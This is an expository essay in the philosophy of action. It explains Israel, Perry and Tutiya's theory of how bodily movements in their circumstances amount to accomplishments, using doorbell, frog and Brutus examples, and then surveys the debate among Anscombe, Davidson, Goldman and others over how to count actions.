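# When a Movement Counts as Bringing Something About: Accomplishment and Success in Action

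## Movements, circumstances and results

The philosophy of action studies what agents do, as opposed to what merely happens to them. Much of it deals with intentions and the reasons for which people act. A narrower problem is how a bodily movement relates to the things a person gets done by making it. A visitor pushes her thumb forward a few millimetres and wakes a neighbour two floors up. Brutus moves his arm and Caesar dies. The results lie outside the agents' bodies, yet people readily say that the visitor woke the neighbour and that Brutus killed Caesar. A theory of accomplishment explains what makes such statements true. David Israel, a computer scientist, and the philosophers John Perry and Syun Tutiya developed one between 1986 and 1993. It starts from the idea that what an agent has done depends on both the movement and the facts around it.

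### Two questions about a raised arm

Most introductions to the philosophy of action begin with Ludwig Wittgenstein's question, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), of what is left over when he subtracts the fact that his arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the common reading, which some philosophers contest. On this reading, an arm's rising is sometimes an action and sometimes not, as when someone tickles a sleeper and the arm jerks up, and the task is to find what the sleeper's movement lacks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws the same distinction between a person who raises her arm to reach a book on top of the bookcase and one whose arm rises because of a spasm, or because someone else is lifting her wrist.

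An old answer is that a desire, a volition or an act of will causes the arm to go up when a person raises it, and that nothing of the sort causes the spasm. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all held some version of this view, and the modern causal theory of intentional action has the same structure but replaces the volition with beliefs, desires and intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that subtracting the arm's rising from the person's raising it presupposes that raising an arm consists of distinct and simpler parts, a rising plus some mental extra. Several of them, including Elizabeth Anscombe, argue that no such decomposition can work. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what is left over when one subtracts being coloured from being red.

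That dispute is about what makes a movement an action. Suppose it is settled, and a woman did raise her arm. She did it in a saleroom, and so bid four hundred pounds for a clock. In a classroom she would have asked to speak, and at the kerb she would have hailed a taxi. Wittgenstein's question doesn't help to explain the difference, because in all three places her arm goes up and she raises it. The cases differ in their setting and the conventions that apply there. Her intention often differs too, but intention alone doesn't determine what she has done. A newcomer who raises her arm to wave at a friend across the saleroom may well have bid, and a woman who means to bid but raises her arm a minute after the hammer falls has not. This leaves the question of what makes a result, such as the bid or the waking of the neighbour, something the agent did.

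Philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, and Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that this makes it difficult to give positive accounts of more elementary forms of agency. Keeping the two questions apart allows an inquiry into results to begin without such accounts. When a frog catches a fly, or a robot arm drops a crate on someone's foot, one can ask what each brought about, and because of which facts, before deciding whether frogs or robots intend anything.

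An account that takes the agent's movement for granted does not settle cases of spasm. If a sleeper's arm jerks and knocks a glass off the bedside table, the account can explain how the glass came to break, but whether the sleeper broke it still depends on the answer to Wittgenstein's question.

### One press of a thumb

Suppose a visitor pushes her thumb forward against a doorbell button. Pushing one's thumb forward in that way is a *movement*, a type of motion that she can perform again tomorrow and that the postman can perform too. Her push at noon on Monday is an *execution* of that movement, one performance by one agent at one time, and it never recurs. This is the ordinary distinction between types and instances. The word "noon" contains two letters if one counts types and four if one counts instances. The moving part need not be biological. Israel, Perry and Tutiya (1991), in *Actions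 and Movements*, speak of an agent's body "or more generally of its movable parts", which would include a robot's gripper.

The *circumstances* are the facts around an execution on which its results depend. On Monday they include an unbroken wire from the button to a battery and a bell in the hall. The wire counts even though the visitor has never seen it and may never have thought about it. A *constraint* is a regularity that connects one type of situation with another. Here it connects the closing of a circuit with the striking of a bell, so with the wire in place, the push makes the bell ring.

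The bell's ringing is a *result*, a state of affairs that the execution brings about. That the visitor has rung the bell is an *accomplishment*, a fact about her that is true because of what her thumb did and how the wire ran. The result is distinct from the accomplishment, since the ringing can be described without mentioning an agent, and a short circuit could have produced the same sound with nobody at the door. If she pushed the button in order to be let in, then being let in is her *end*, the state of affairs against which we judge the push a success or a failure.

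Overnight someone cuts the wire. At noon on Tuesday the visitor comes back and executes the same movement again, pushing her thumb forward the same distance with the same force. She waits on the step with the same confidence, but the bell doesn't ring. She has pressed the button, which is an accomplishment of a sort, but she has not rung the bell. Since neither her thumb nor her state of mind has changed since Monday, the different result must come from the wire.

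It makes little sense to ask what a movement accomplishes without specifying a particular execution and its circumstances. The same push of a thumb rings a bell at a door, calls a lift in an office, and does almost nothing in mid-air.

Very different movements can also lead to the same kind of action. In *What's Necessary to Hide?*, a paper on representing action verbs for reasoning about actions, Allen asked when one can say that an action has occurred, and left aside how agents perform it. Turning on a light usually takes a flick of the switch, but sometimes it takes tightening the bulb or hitting the wall. The three movements have no common pattern, but they all result in the light coming on.

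These cases show that kinds of action are not kinds of movement, but Monday's push and Monday's ringing of the bell could still be a single event. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that in such cases there is one event, which people describe sometimes by the movement and sometimes by its effects.

### Constraints and restrictions

A constraint, in the sense used above, is a lawlike regularity that links one type of situation to another. The term comes from situation theory, a framework for describing information and meaning that Perry developed with the logician Jon Barwise. It is likely to mislead, because in everyday English and in most writing about machines a constraint limits what someone or something may do, while a constraint in this sense forbids nothing. Moore and Israel (1986), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, give two examples: smoke means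 fire, and the number of rings in a tree trunk bears information about the tree's age. Particular smoke carries information about a particular fire because of the regularity linking smoke to fire. The regularity can also come from a convention instead of a law of nature, as when the rules of the saleroom make a raised arm a bid.

Constraints hold only under certain conditions. As Moore and Israel point out, unsupported bodies heavier than air fall toward the Earth, but not in a spaceship. The doorbell constraint likewise requires a charged battery and a hammer that nobody has wrapped in cloth. It is partly a matter of choice which conditions to write into the constraint and which to list among the circumstances. One can say that pressing a properly wired button always rings the bell, or that pressing buttons rings bells wherever the wiring is sound. The wiring has to appear in one place or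 the other, because an account that omitted it would not distinguish Monday's case from Tuesday's.

A *restriction* is a limit on the means an agent may use or the side effects she may cause. If a visitor wants to be let in without waking the baby, her end is to be let in, and not waking the baby is a restriction on how she achieves it. If she rings the bell and the baby wakes, she has violated the restriction through a constraint, namely that bells regularly wake babies.

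### Where the analysis came from

The underlying idea came partly from the study of language. In 1986 Robert Moore and David Israel, both at SRI International, a research institute in California, reported to the United States Air Force on a year's work on belief and rational action. Israel wrote the appendix on action, in which he credits Perry with the proposal to treat the meaning of a type of bodily movement as a relation between circumstances and the resulting action.

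Israel grants that it is odd to ask what a movement means. His model is the sentence "I am taller than you". If Israel says it to Moore in 1986, his remark is true if and only if Israel is taller than Moore on that day. If Ronald Reagan had said it to Barry Goldwater twenty years earlier, its truth would have depended on the heights of those two men. The sentence has the same meaning on both occasions, and that meaning fixes how the truth of a remark depends on who is speaking, to whom and when. On Perry's proposal, a movement is like the sentence, an execution is like someone's uttering it, and the action is like what the speaker says by uttering it. Computer scientists had already described the meaning of a program instruction in a similar way, as a relation between states of the machine, and researchers on automated planning had described types of act as relations between states of the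 world.

Israel tried the proposal out on frogs. A certain pattern of light on a hungry frog's eyes makes it turn its head to the right and shoot out its tongue. Kermit and Prince are two frogs in different places, each with a single fly buzzing to its right. Kermit's fly is Henry and Prince's is Dick. Both frogs execute the same movement, and if all goes well Kermit catches Henry while Prince catches Dick. With an agent *a*, a place and time *l*, and circumstances *c*, one can write the pattern like this, lightly adapting Israel's notation:

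*a*, *l*, *c* ⟦ head right, tongue out ⟧ *a* catches *o* at *l*

The double brackets enclose the movement. The things that vary from one execution to the next are on the left, and the resulting action is on the right. The letter *o* stands for the object that the circumstances supply, the thing that ends up on the tongue, and it appears only in the action. Nothing in the turn of Kermit's head corresponds to Henry in particular, and the same turn would have caught Dick if he had been flying in Henry's place.

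Israel treats the movement as a separate item, even though what matters in the end is the fly, because the psychological regularities extend only as far as the movement. Members of a species resemble one another, so the same perceptual state, together with hunger, makes any normal frog turn and strike. No comparable law connects that state with catching Henry. In the usual picture of rational action, a belief and a desire lead directly to a deed such as taking a walk. In Israel's revised picture, a mental state causes a movement, and the movement, in its circumstances, constitutes the deed.

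The argument is most convincing for creatures with a small, nearly fixed repertoire of movements, and Moore and Israel describe the organisms they start from as partly imaginary. It is less clear that human behaviour sorts as neatly into types of movement, since one person may ring a bell with a thumb and another may ring the same bell with an elbow. This is a problem for the psychology more than for the analysis of results, because Monday's push needed the wire to ring the bell however finely one sorts the movements.

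In their 1991 paper for an artificial intelligence conference, Israel and colleagues treat actions as properties that agents have in virtue of the movements they make and the wider circumstances in which they make them. They also define what it is for one action to be a way of doing another. They meant the account to become part of a theory of intelligent action that would cover both humans and autonomous robots, but for the time being they set aside information processing and thought. On this account, therefore, an agent can do something without meaning to do it.

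The discussion returned to motives two years later with *Executions, Motivations, and Accomplishments* (Israel, Perry and Tutiya 1993), which opens with Brutus, who wants to kill Caesar. He believes that Caesar is an ordinary mortal and that plunging a knife into such a man's heart is a way of killing him. He remembers that he has a knife and sees that Caesar is standing on his left. All this motivates him to stab the man to his left, and in doing so he kills Caesar. If another senator had been standing there, the same arm movement might have killed the wrong man.

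### What she did, whether it worked, whether she meant it

Brutus is a simple example because he did what he wanted to do and did it on purpose. Other cases are less simple, and we have to ask separately what the agent accomplished, whether it was a success, and whether the agent intended it.

Suppose someone has mended the wire and the visitor is back on the step, hoping her friend will let her in. She presses the button and the bell rings. The friend is out, but the noise wakes the neighbour. What the visitor accomplished includes ringing the bell, which she meant to do, and waking the neighbour, which she presumably did not. Whether the push was a success depends on the end one has in mind. It succeeded as a way of ringing the bell but has so far failed as a way of getting in.

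If the neighbour comes downstairs angry and opens the door, the visitor gets inside, as she wanted, because she pressed the button. It is harder to say whether she intentionally got herself let in, since she was counting on someone else to open the door.

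## How a movement in its circumstances becomes an accomplishment

When the visitor rings the bell, something new becomes true of her. Israel and colleagues (1991) accordingly treat an action as a property that one agent can have and another can lack. Killing Caesar is a property of Brutus, not of his arm, although he would not have it if his arm had stayed still.

Their full phrase is "content properties", and Israel's appendix to the 1986 report by Moore and Israel suggests how to understand "content". There the content of a remark is what the speaker says on a particular occasion, rather than the fixed meaning of the sentence. Suppose Israel tells Moore "I am taller than you", and their colleague Ray Perrault, looking first at Israel and then at Moore, says "He's taller than he is". The sentences differ in meaning, but both speakers have said the same thing. If actions are like contents,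 different movements can likewise give two agents the same property. For example, Brutus could have killed Caesar with a different movement, by using his left hand.

George's *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement* takes as an epigraph Davidson's remark, "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature." Someone who thinks of actions as properties can agree that Brutus's own exertions ended when he moved his arm. But killing Caesar is still a different property from moving an arm, since most people who move their arms don't kill anyone. This difference between the properties doesn't settle how many events took place.

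### The meaning of a movement

Israel models the link between movements and actions on natural information. In one of his examples, a hydrangea flowers red if the soil in which it first grew was rich in iron. Suppose two red hydrangeas that first grew in different patches of soil now stand side by side. The redness of each carries the information that its own original patch contained iron. The plants are in the same state, and that state has a single meaning, which Israel takes to be a relation between a plant's being red and a fact about the soil in which it first grew. To get from this meaning to a fact about a particular patch of soil, one has to know which plant it is and where it first grew.

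The redness of a hydrangea is linked to something in the past. A movement is linked to what comes of it, but the pattern is otherwise the same. With *M* for any movement and *A* for any action, the notation for the frogs becomes:

*a*, *l*, *c* ⟦ *M* ⟧ *a* does *A* at *l*

The meaning of *M* is the whole relation, with an entry for each combination of agent, location and circumstances. For the push of a thumb, one entry pairs the circumstances at the visitor's door with ringing a bell, and another pairs those in the office with calling a lift.

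Israel's two frogs likewise make the same movement but accomplish different things, since Kermit catches Henry and Prince catches Dick. If no fly had been within reach, Kermit would only have turned his head and put out his tongue. Israel reports that when two flies are buzzing a little way apart, a real frog strikes midway between them and misses both. But a strike at the middle of a dense swarm has a good chance of catching something.

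The circumstances can also include facts about the agent's own body. Israel imagines that Kermit's tongue is six inches long and Prince's only four, and that each frog's fly is five inches away. Both frogs turn to the right and stick their tongues out as far as they will go. Kermit catches his fly, Henry, but Prince misses his, Dick, by an inch. On this description, the frogs execute the same movement, but their tongues differ in length. Israel points out that one could also sort movements more finely, counting a six-inch extension as one type and a four-inch extension as another. Prince would then be unable to execute Kermit's movement at all. Prince misses Dick under either classification, but the choice determines whether tongue length belongs to the movement or to the circumstances.

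Movements can last longer than the flick of a tongue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists actions that take more than an instant as a challenge for Davidson's causal theory of intentional action. Israel describes long movements using something like the "until" construct in programming, which repeats a step until some condition holds. He imagines frogs that hunt by returning to red hydrangeas, where flies tend to gather. Such a frog might wander about until it sees or smells a red hydrangea, and then stop. This description doesn't specify a particular bush, so a frog that lost sight of Henry near one bush may execute the movement and arrive back at that bush, or at another a long way off if that is the one in its path.

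The comparison with programs extends to instructions such as "add one to *x*". If *x* is 4 before the computer executes this instruction, it is 5 afterwards, and if it is 9, it becomes 10. The resulting number depends on the state of the machine, but the instruction still has a definite meaning, which is the relation that pairs each state before execution with the state after.

Researchers on automated planning use the same sort of relation to reason backwards from a goal. In work that Moore and Israel summarise, a planning program starts from a condition that is to hold after an act and computes the weakest condition that must hold before it, a step called regression. For the doorbell, regressing the condition that the bell is ringing after the push yields the circumstances that the ringing requires, which are roughly that the wire is sound, the battery has charge and nobody has muffled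 the hammer.

Satisfying the regressed condition is not quite enough for an accomplishment. Suppose a short circuit has already set the bell ringing, and it will keep ringing whatever the visitor does. The bell is then ringing after she pushes the button, so the condition is satisfied, but she has not rung it. A relation between states of the world records what is true before and after, but not who brought it about. Israel's relation has an agent and an action on the right-hand side where the planning relation has only a state, so it can at least express the difference between "the bell is ringing" and "she has rung the bell". However, the notation presupposes what makes the second statement true and does not explain it.

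Another difference is that a programmer can in principle write out a computer's complete state, because its memory is finite, but no one could write out all the circumstances of a push on a doorstep. In practice, people mention the few facts that might easily have been otherwise, such as the wire, and assume the rest are normal.

### Doing one thing by doing another

Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him, and stabbed him by moving his arm. "By" links things the same person did, and Israel and colleagues define it alongside "way of". The definitions that follow are reconstructed from the 1986 notation and may differ in wording from the 1991 paper.

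Doing *A* is a **way of** doing *B* in circumstances of kind *C* if there is a constraint by which an agent's doing *A* in such circumstances produces, or amounts to, that agent's doing *B*. Agent *a* does *B* **by** doing *A* at *l* if *a* executes some movement at *l* in circumstances of kind *C* and thereby does *A*, and doing *A* is a way of doing *B* in such circumstances.

The first definition is about types of action, and it can hold when nobody has done anything. Stabbing Caesar was already a way of killing him on the evening before the assassination. The second definition requires someone to actually perform the action. On Tuesday, with the wire cut, pressing the button was still a way of ringing the bell in circumstances that include an intact wire. The visitor pressed the button, but she did not ring the bell by pressing it, because the circumstances were not of that kind.

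In the story that opens the 1993 paper by Israel and colleagues, Brutus believes that stabbing Caesar is a way of killing him "given this", that is, given that Caesar is mortal. This supports making the way-of relation depend on circumstances.

The phrase "produces, or amounts to" covers two relations. Israel similarly writes that the frog's movement "results in or constitutes" a catch. Pressing a button produces the ringing of a bell, a separate event in another part of the house. In another of Israel's examples, a man in Palo Alto walks south, and this constitutes walking towards Mountain View because Mountain View is south of Palo Alto. Nothing further has to happen after his steps. The bid in the saleroom works the same way, except that it depends on the rules of the auction instead of geography.

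A simpler definition, on which *A* is a way of doing *B* whenever everyone who does *A* in the given circumstances also does *B*, gets the direction wrong. Suppose people can ring a certain bell only by pressing its button. Everyone who rings the bell has then pressed the button, so the simpler definition would make ringing the bell a way of pressing the button.

It is also not enough to require that a constraint connect the two actions. Constraints in Israel's sense can run from an effect to its cause, as when smoke means fire or a ringing bell means that someone has pressed the button. For "by" we need the constraints that run from what the agent does to what comes of it, and picking these out requires some prior understanding of what it is for one thing to produce or constitute another. The analysis therefore explains accomplishment partly in terms of causation, which it leaves unexplained.

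The relation expressed by "by" runs in one direction and forms chains. If Brutus stabs Caesar by thrusting his arm, and kills him by stabbing him, then he kills him by thrusting his arm, provided that the circumstances needed for each step all hold on the same occasion.

### Brutus, step by step

In the 1993 opening, stabbing means plunging a knife into the victim's heart. The arm movement and the constraints are not specified in the story, and there is more than one way to fill them in. We will take the movement to be a hard thrust of the right arm across the body to the left, with the fist closed. In the story, Brutus only remembers that he has a knife, so we will also assume that he has since drawn it.

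At first, Brutus is only thrusting his fist to his left. But he is gripping a knife in that fist, and a rigid object held firmly moves with the hand. So in these circumstances, thrusting his arm is a way of thrusting the knife.

Caesar is standing on the left, within Brutus's reach. His chest is level with the blade and covered only by cloth. A sharp point driven hard against cloth and flesh goes through them, so thrusting the knife is a way of plunging it into the heart of the man on the left. Because that man is Caesar, Brutus has stabbed Caesar without any further event having to occur.

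Caesar is also alive, and an ordinary mortal. Ordinary mortals die when a blade pierces the heart, at least where no surgeon can repair it. By this constraint stabbing Caesar is a way of killing him. We can now write down two entries for the same execution:

Brutus, *l*, *c* ⟦ thrust left ⟧ Brutus stabs Caesar at *l*

Brutus, *l*, *c* ⟦ thrust left ⟧ Brutus kills Caesar at *l*

The following table keeps the thrust exactly as it was and changes one fact at a time.

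| Fact changed | What Brutus accomplishes | What becomes of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The fist is empty | He punches Caesar in the chest | It breaks before the knife |
| Caesar is on the right | He thrusts a knife into the air | It breaks before the stabbing |
| Caesar wears a breastplate under his toga | He strikes the armour and perhaps dents it | It breaks before the stabbing |
| Another senator is on the left | He stabs and kills that senator | It holds, with a different victim |
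| Caesar is not an ordinary mortal | He stabs Caesar but does not kill him | It breaks before the killing |
| Caesar died a moment ago and is still upright | He plunges a knife into a dead man's heart | It breaks before the killing |

In most of the rows, a fact that some constraint requires is missing, and the chain stops there. When the other senator is in Caesar's place, every constraint still applies. The knife still follows the hand and the pierced heart still stops, but Brutus acquires a property involving a different man, just as catching Henry differs from catching Dick.

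The case in which Caesar is already dead is harder. Brutus has not killed anyone, because killing requires a living victim, and the constraint about pierced hearts links a living person before the thrust to a dead one after it. But as in the original story, Caesar is dead afterwards with a knife in his heart, so someone who looked only at the state of the world after the thrust would credit Brutus with a killing.

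Other changes make no difference to what Brutus accomplishes. His motives, his beliefs and the colour of Caesar's toga can all vary, as long as his arm moves in the same way. If Brutus had thought that the man on his left was Cicero, he would still have killed Caesar. His beliefs help to explain why his arm moved, but the arm's movement determines where the knife goes.

We can also add facts. If Caesar is the ruler of Rome, then in killing him Brutus has killed the ruler of Rome. If Caesar owes a senator money, Brutus has killed the senator's debtor. Brutus doesn't have to do anything more for either to be true, and he may not know about the debt. An execution therefore gives an agent an indefinitely long list of properties, most of which nobody will think to mention.

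### Relative, but not a matter of whim

Israel says that meaning and information are relative to both circumstances and constraints, and that the same is true of movements. The Brutus table varies the circumstances but not the constraints. The effect of changing the constraints is clearest in language, where conventions differ from place to place.

Perry returned to the theory of action in *Critical Pragmatics* (2011), a later book on language written with the philosopher Kepa Korta. In *Introduction* (2023), which opens a journal issue about the book, Genovesi and Garmendia quote its claim that utterances share the general structure of actions, in which an agent accomplishes things by moving her body in various circumstances. They also retell the book's first example, in which a philosopher called John lands at Hondarribia airport in the Basque Country, where two students meet him, and produces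 sounds that the book writes as "/ninaizdjon/". One student, Larraitz, hears clumsy Basque for "I am John". The other, Joana, knows that John likes jokes about identity statements and hears the English sentence "Nina is John".

By the conventions of Basque, the movements of John's lips and tongue amount to introducing himself, though in English the same movements would amount to saying something peculiar about a woman called Nina. Larraitz is right, because John was trying to speak Basque. But he has also puzzled Joana, which is an accomplishment too, though presumably not one he wanted.

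The example raises a difficulty for any account that sets aside the agent's mind. The rules of the auction apply to everyone in the saleroom, whatever they mean by raising an arm. At the airport, however, the conventions of Basque seem to apply because John was trying to speak Basque. Some constraints, then, may apply to a movement only if the agent has a certain intention. Similarly, when Israel introduces the sentence "I am taller than you", he assumes that the utterance is, roughly speaking, intentional, but he makes no such assumption about the movement of the frog's tongue. It is natural for language to depend on intention in this way. *Philosophy of Language and Action Theory (2023)*, a handbook chapter that develops the same approach, describes language as a system for doing things and takes utterances as basic, and people ordinarily produce utterances on purpose.

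Physical background conditions can change too. Israel quotes a passage in which Perry imagines reaching for a glass of water where gravity is much weaker than on Earth. The movement that normally gets him a drink might send the water all over his face, or he might miss the glass and propel himself backwards. The laws of physics are the same in both places, but lifting a glass in that way brings the water to one's lips only within a certain range of gravity.

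Israel's account of information suggests that what a person has done isn't up to whoever describes it, despite all this relativity. He says that the information a state carries isn't "a matter of whim or fancy", and even that there can be a natural science of content. He does reject the idea that a state has its content by itself, apart from any regularity or surroundings.

His answer applies fairly easily to actions. Oxford is north of Southampton and south of Birmingham, and both are matters of fact. Similarly, given the wire and the constraint about circuits, the push on Monday rang the bell, and a witness who denies it is wrong. Brutus may have acted lawfully if the law in force permitted killing tyrants, but he committed a crime if it forbade this, and a Roman lawyer has to find out which law was in force. People describing what Brutus did have some freedom to choose which of his many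 accomplishments to mention, but they can't add one that he lacks.

### How much the analysis lets in

Caesar's death led to civil wars and eventually to the rule of Augustus. The notation does not rule out counting that rule as something Brutus accomplished, because it sets no limit on how much *c* may contain. If *c* contains everything that was the case in Rome in March of 44 BC, including the ambitions of Caesar's heir and the state of the legions, and if history unfolds lawfully from there, then the thrust of Brutus's arm leads to the rule of Augustus as surely as the visitor's push leads to the sound of the bell.

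Admitting only constraints that hold across a wide range of normal circumstances would exclude such consequences, but it would also exclude accidental doings, and covering those is one of the main reasons for having the theory. Israel states his generalisation about hungry frogs with this restriction. It would exclude the rule of Augustus, since there is no regularity by which stabbing a ruler brings his great-nephew to power. But Israel also allows that a frog may catch, by sheer accident, a fly it wasn't aiming at, and he still counts catching that fly as the action the frog performed. The restriction would exclude this case, along with those in which people break windows or wake neighbours through coincidences that will never recur.

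It seems better to accept the distant consequence as an accomplishment and look closely at how we describe it. Brutus did something that led to the rule of Augustus, and few historians would object to saying so. But it would be false to say that Brutus put Augustus in power, since that phrase suggests appointing him or fighting on his side. Verbs such as "kill", "stab" and "appoint" have their own conditions, and often require a fairly direct route from the movement to the result. The analysis identifies the results that follow from the execution in its circumstances, and the meaning of each verb determines which of them it can describe. The drawback is that having accomplished something, in this broad sense, implies very little about credit or blame.

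The analysis also covers bodily movements that the agent does not control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person who coughs, sneezes, blushes or thrashes about in a seizure has in some minimal sense "done" these things, although she is usually passive. If the visitor sneezes on the doorstep and wakes the baby, the notation applies to the sneeze just as it would to a push. Requiring that the agent control the movement would exclude the sneeze without restricting the theory to creatures with intentions. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a spider walking across a table directly controls its movements, and that purposeful animal behaviour of this kind is already a low-level sort of active doing. The requirement would include the spider's movements and probably the frog's, and exclude the seizure. But it would have to come from a theory of control, because a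 movement's relation to its circumstances is the same whether or not anyone controls it.

Omissions are more troublesome. Israel and colleagues write that "Most actions, perhaps all, involve movements", and cases in which someone does nothing show why this caution is sensible. Some are easy: a child who keeps still in a cupboard is using her muscles, and keeping still can go between the double brackets like any other movement. A harder case is a gardener who promises to water the roses but spends the week asleep in a deckchair, and the roses die. His sleeping didn't kill them, since they would have died in the same way if he had spent the week dancing.

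One could extend the analysis with a negative clause, such as "none of the gardener's movements that week was, in its circumstances, a watering of the roses". This is also true of the postman's movements, but few people would say that the postman let the roses die. The difference is that the gardener promised to water them. The promise can be included in the circumstances, and by a conventional constraint, someone who promises to do something and then doesn't do it has broken a promise. The analysis therefore easily yields "he broke his promise". It is much less clear that it yields "he killed the roses", or that it should.

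The planning research in Moore and Israel's report partly helps explain inaction. By one of its theorems, a condition holds at a given point in a plan if it held at the start or an act made it true, and nothing has undone it since. So a planner can sometimes reach a goal, such as keeping a vase unbroken, by leaving things alone. But the theorem assumes that only acts change the world, so it doesn't cover changes that happen without an act, such as roses drying out.

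Purely mental acts fit the pattern too. A woman in a shop can add two prices in her head and work out what she owes without moving anything we would ordinarily call a movable part of her. We could put this mental process between the brackets in place of a movement and leave the rest of the pattern unchanged. In doing the addition she has worked out her bill if the price tags are right, but if one is wrong, she has not, even though she added the same numbers correctly. Her accomplishment depends on circumstances just as it does with the doorbell. The extension also suits the model for the whole idea, the program instruction, since a computer can execute one without moving anything on the outside.

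Israel drew the line between the process and its circumstances at the movement, where the laws of frog psychology stop applying. He adds that one could draw it further in, at the nerve signals to the muscles. Mental addition sends no such signals, or none that matter, so anyone who extends the theory to it has to draw the line somewhere else.

Finally, a person can perform some actions only if she has something in mind. Suppose a woman crouches behind a hedge to tie her shoelace, and a man she hasn't noticed loses sight of her. It would be odd to say that she has hidden from him, though someone who was hiding could have crouched behind the same hedge in the same posture. Allen, who took hiding as his test case, concluded that stating when such actions have occurred requires good models of time, belief and intention. The notation allows us to include the agent's beliefs and intentions among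 the circumstances, which already include the length of a frog's tongue, but Israel and colleagues chose to leave beliefs and intentions out in 1991. Without them, the account works well for ringing, stabbing and catching, which an agent can do without being aware of it, but it cannot distinguish hiding from merely being out of sight.

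## Whether doing one thing by doing another is one action or two

Brutus thrust his arm once, and in doing so he stabbed Caesar and killed him. The definitions of "way of" and "by" connect the thrust, the stabbing and the killing, but they leave open how many actions Brutus performed. He may have performed one action that can be described in three ways, or three linked actions. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the 1950s, and their answers amount to rival accounts of what "by" connects.

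### One action under several descriptions

The standard example comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump that replenishes the water supply of a house. Someone has poisoned the water, and the man wants the people in the house to drink it. He is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the supply and poisoning the household. Anscombe asks whether he is performing four actions or only one.

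Anscombe answers that there is one action, and she orders the descriptions of it from A to D. Each description after the first gives an intention the man has in doing what the previous one describes. He moves his arm to operate the pump, and he operates the pump to replenish the supply. The last description also gives his intention in everything earlier, so it is equally true that he is moving his arm to poison the household. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, reads her as suggesting that circumstances outside the action may explain why the further descriptions apply to it, though he finds it hard to tell which circumstances she would include. For the pumper, the obvious candidates are the pipe to the house, the poison, and the fact that the household drinks the water.

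Other descriptions fall outside the order. If the man's pumping scares a squirrel, "scaring a squirrel" also describes what he is doing, but he isn't pumping to scare it. Anscombe holds that one action can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. This is easy to understand if a single thing has all the descriptions. She later compared philosophers who count a separate action for each description to someone who thinks the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* are two men.

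Donald Davidson adopted this view and extended it. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. For Davidson the man performs only one action, a movement of his body, and these are three descriptions of that event. He calls an action *primitive*, or basic, if the agent does not do it by doing something else. He says that all primitive actions are bodily movements and, in a passage quoted in Zárdai's *Agents in Movement*, that "these are all the actions there are". He uses "bodily movement" broadly enough to include standing fast and doing a sum in one's head.

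Joel Feinberg named this pattern the *accordion effect* in 1965. Like an accordion, the description of what someone did can be squeezed to mention only flipping the switch, or stretched to include alarming the burglar. A description can stretch to include a result only if it uses a verb that means causing that result. If a man's joke makes a stranger laugh, we can describe what he did as "he made the stranger laugh", but not as "he laughed".

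It is also unclear how far we can describe a person's action by its effects when someone else acts in between. In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman considers a man who hires an assassin. Many people would say that only the assassin killed the victim. Hyman replies that to kill is to cause a death, and that we readily say Stalin killed millions and Louis XIV built Versailles. On his view, someone who denies that the man killed the victim means only that the man didn't do it personally.

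Davidson argues that the movement and the killing are the same action. In his example, a queen kills a king by moving her hand so as to pour poison into his ear. Moving her hand was doing something that caused his death. Doing something that causes a death, he argues, is the same as causing a death, and in a case like this, causing a death is the same as killing. So the queen's killing the king was her moving her hand. He also suggests that it is absurd to suppose she has anything left to do once she has moved her hand.

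Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, object that Davidson's argument for identifying the queen's killing of the king with her hand movement assumes what it is meant to prove. Anyone who does something that causes a death has caused a death, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that the thing she did is identical with her causing the death. They agree that the queen killed the king by moving her hand and had nothing more to do. But once a white billiard ball has struck a red one, nothing more is needed for the red ball to start rolling, and the strike and the rolling are still two events. This reply undermines Davidson's argument, though it does not show that the killing and the hand movement are distinct.

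### A separate act for every property

Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) defends the opposite view. For Goldman, a particular act is an agent's having a certain property at a certain time. Moving one's arm and poisoning a household are different properties, so the pumper performs at least four acts. Some of these acts *generate* others, and Goldman distinguishes four ways they can do so.

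In *causal generation*, the first act causes an event, and the second act consists in the agent's causing that event. The visitor's pressing the button causes the bell to ring, and so generates her ringing the bell. In *conventional generation*, a rule makes the first act count as the second in certain circumstances, as when a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window. *Simple generation* needs neither a further effect nor a rule. If George has jumped six feet and Ann now jumps six feet three, her jump generates her outjumping George, because the two heights together guarantee that she has outjumped him. In *augmentation generation*, the second act is the first with some detail added, such as its manner. Ann's running generates her running at eight miles an hour.

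The first three kinds each fit one half of the phrase "produces, or amounts to" in the definition of "way of". Causal generation is a case of producing. In conventional generation, such as the bid at the auction, and simple generation, such as the walk towards Mountain View, the first act amounts to the second. Augmentation fits less well, since we would not say that Ann ran at eight miles an hour by running. In the analysis by Israel and colleagues, her speed can be part of the movement if we sort movements finely enough.

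Despite its name, causal generation doesn't mean that one act causes another. The press causes the bell to ring, but it doesn't cause the visitor's act of ringing it. Arthur Danto, who introduced the term "basic action", at first held that every non-basic action is caused by another action, but later changed his mind.

The most obvious objection to Goldman is that he counts too many acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that pumping, pumping while smiling and pumping at noon are different properties, so a man who smiles as he pumps at noon performs three pumpings. Also, if the man's pumping occurred at noon, we would expect it to be the same thing as his pumping at noon, but Goldman has to deny this. He can reply that generation links all these acts into a single structure, an "act-tree". The larger number of acts then doesn't mean that the man is doing more than he is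 on Anscombe's view, and anyone who wants a smaller number can count act-trees instead of acts.

One reason to favour Goldman's view is that the different descriptions don't seem interchangeable. It sounds right to say that the pumper's moving his hands caused the poisoning of the household, but if the moving and the poisoning were one event, that event would have caused itself.

### Larger actions and causings

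A third group of philosophers, including J. L. Austin and Carl Ginet, hold that the larger action contains the smaller one as a part. On this view, the pumper's poisoning of the household starts with the movement of his arm and also includes some of what follows, such as the flow of the water and the effect of the poison, so it is neither identical with the arm movement nor wholly separate from it.

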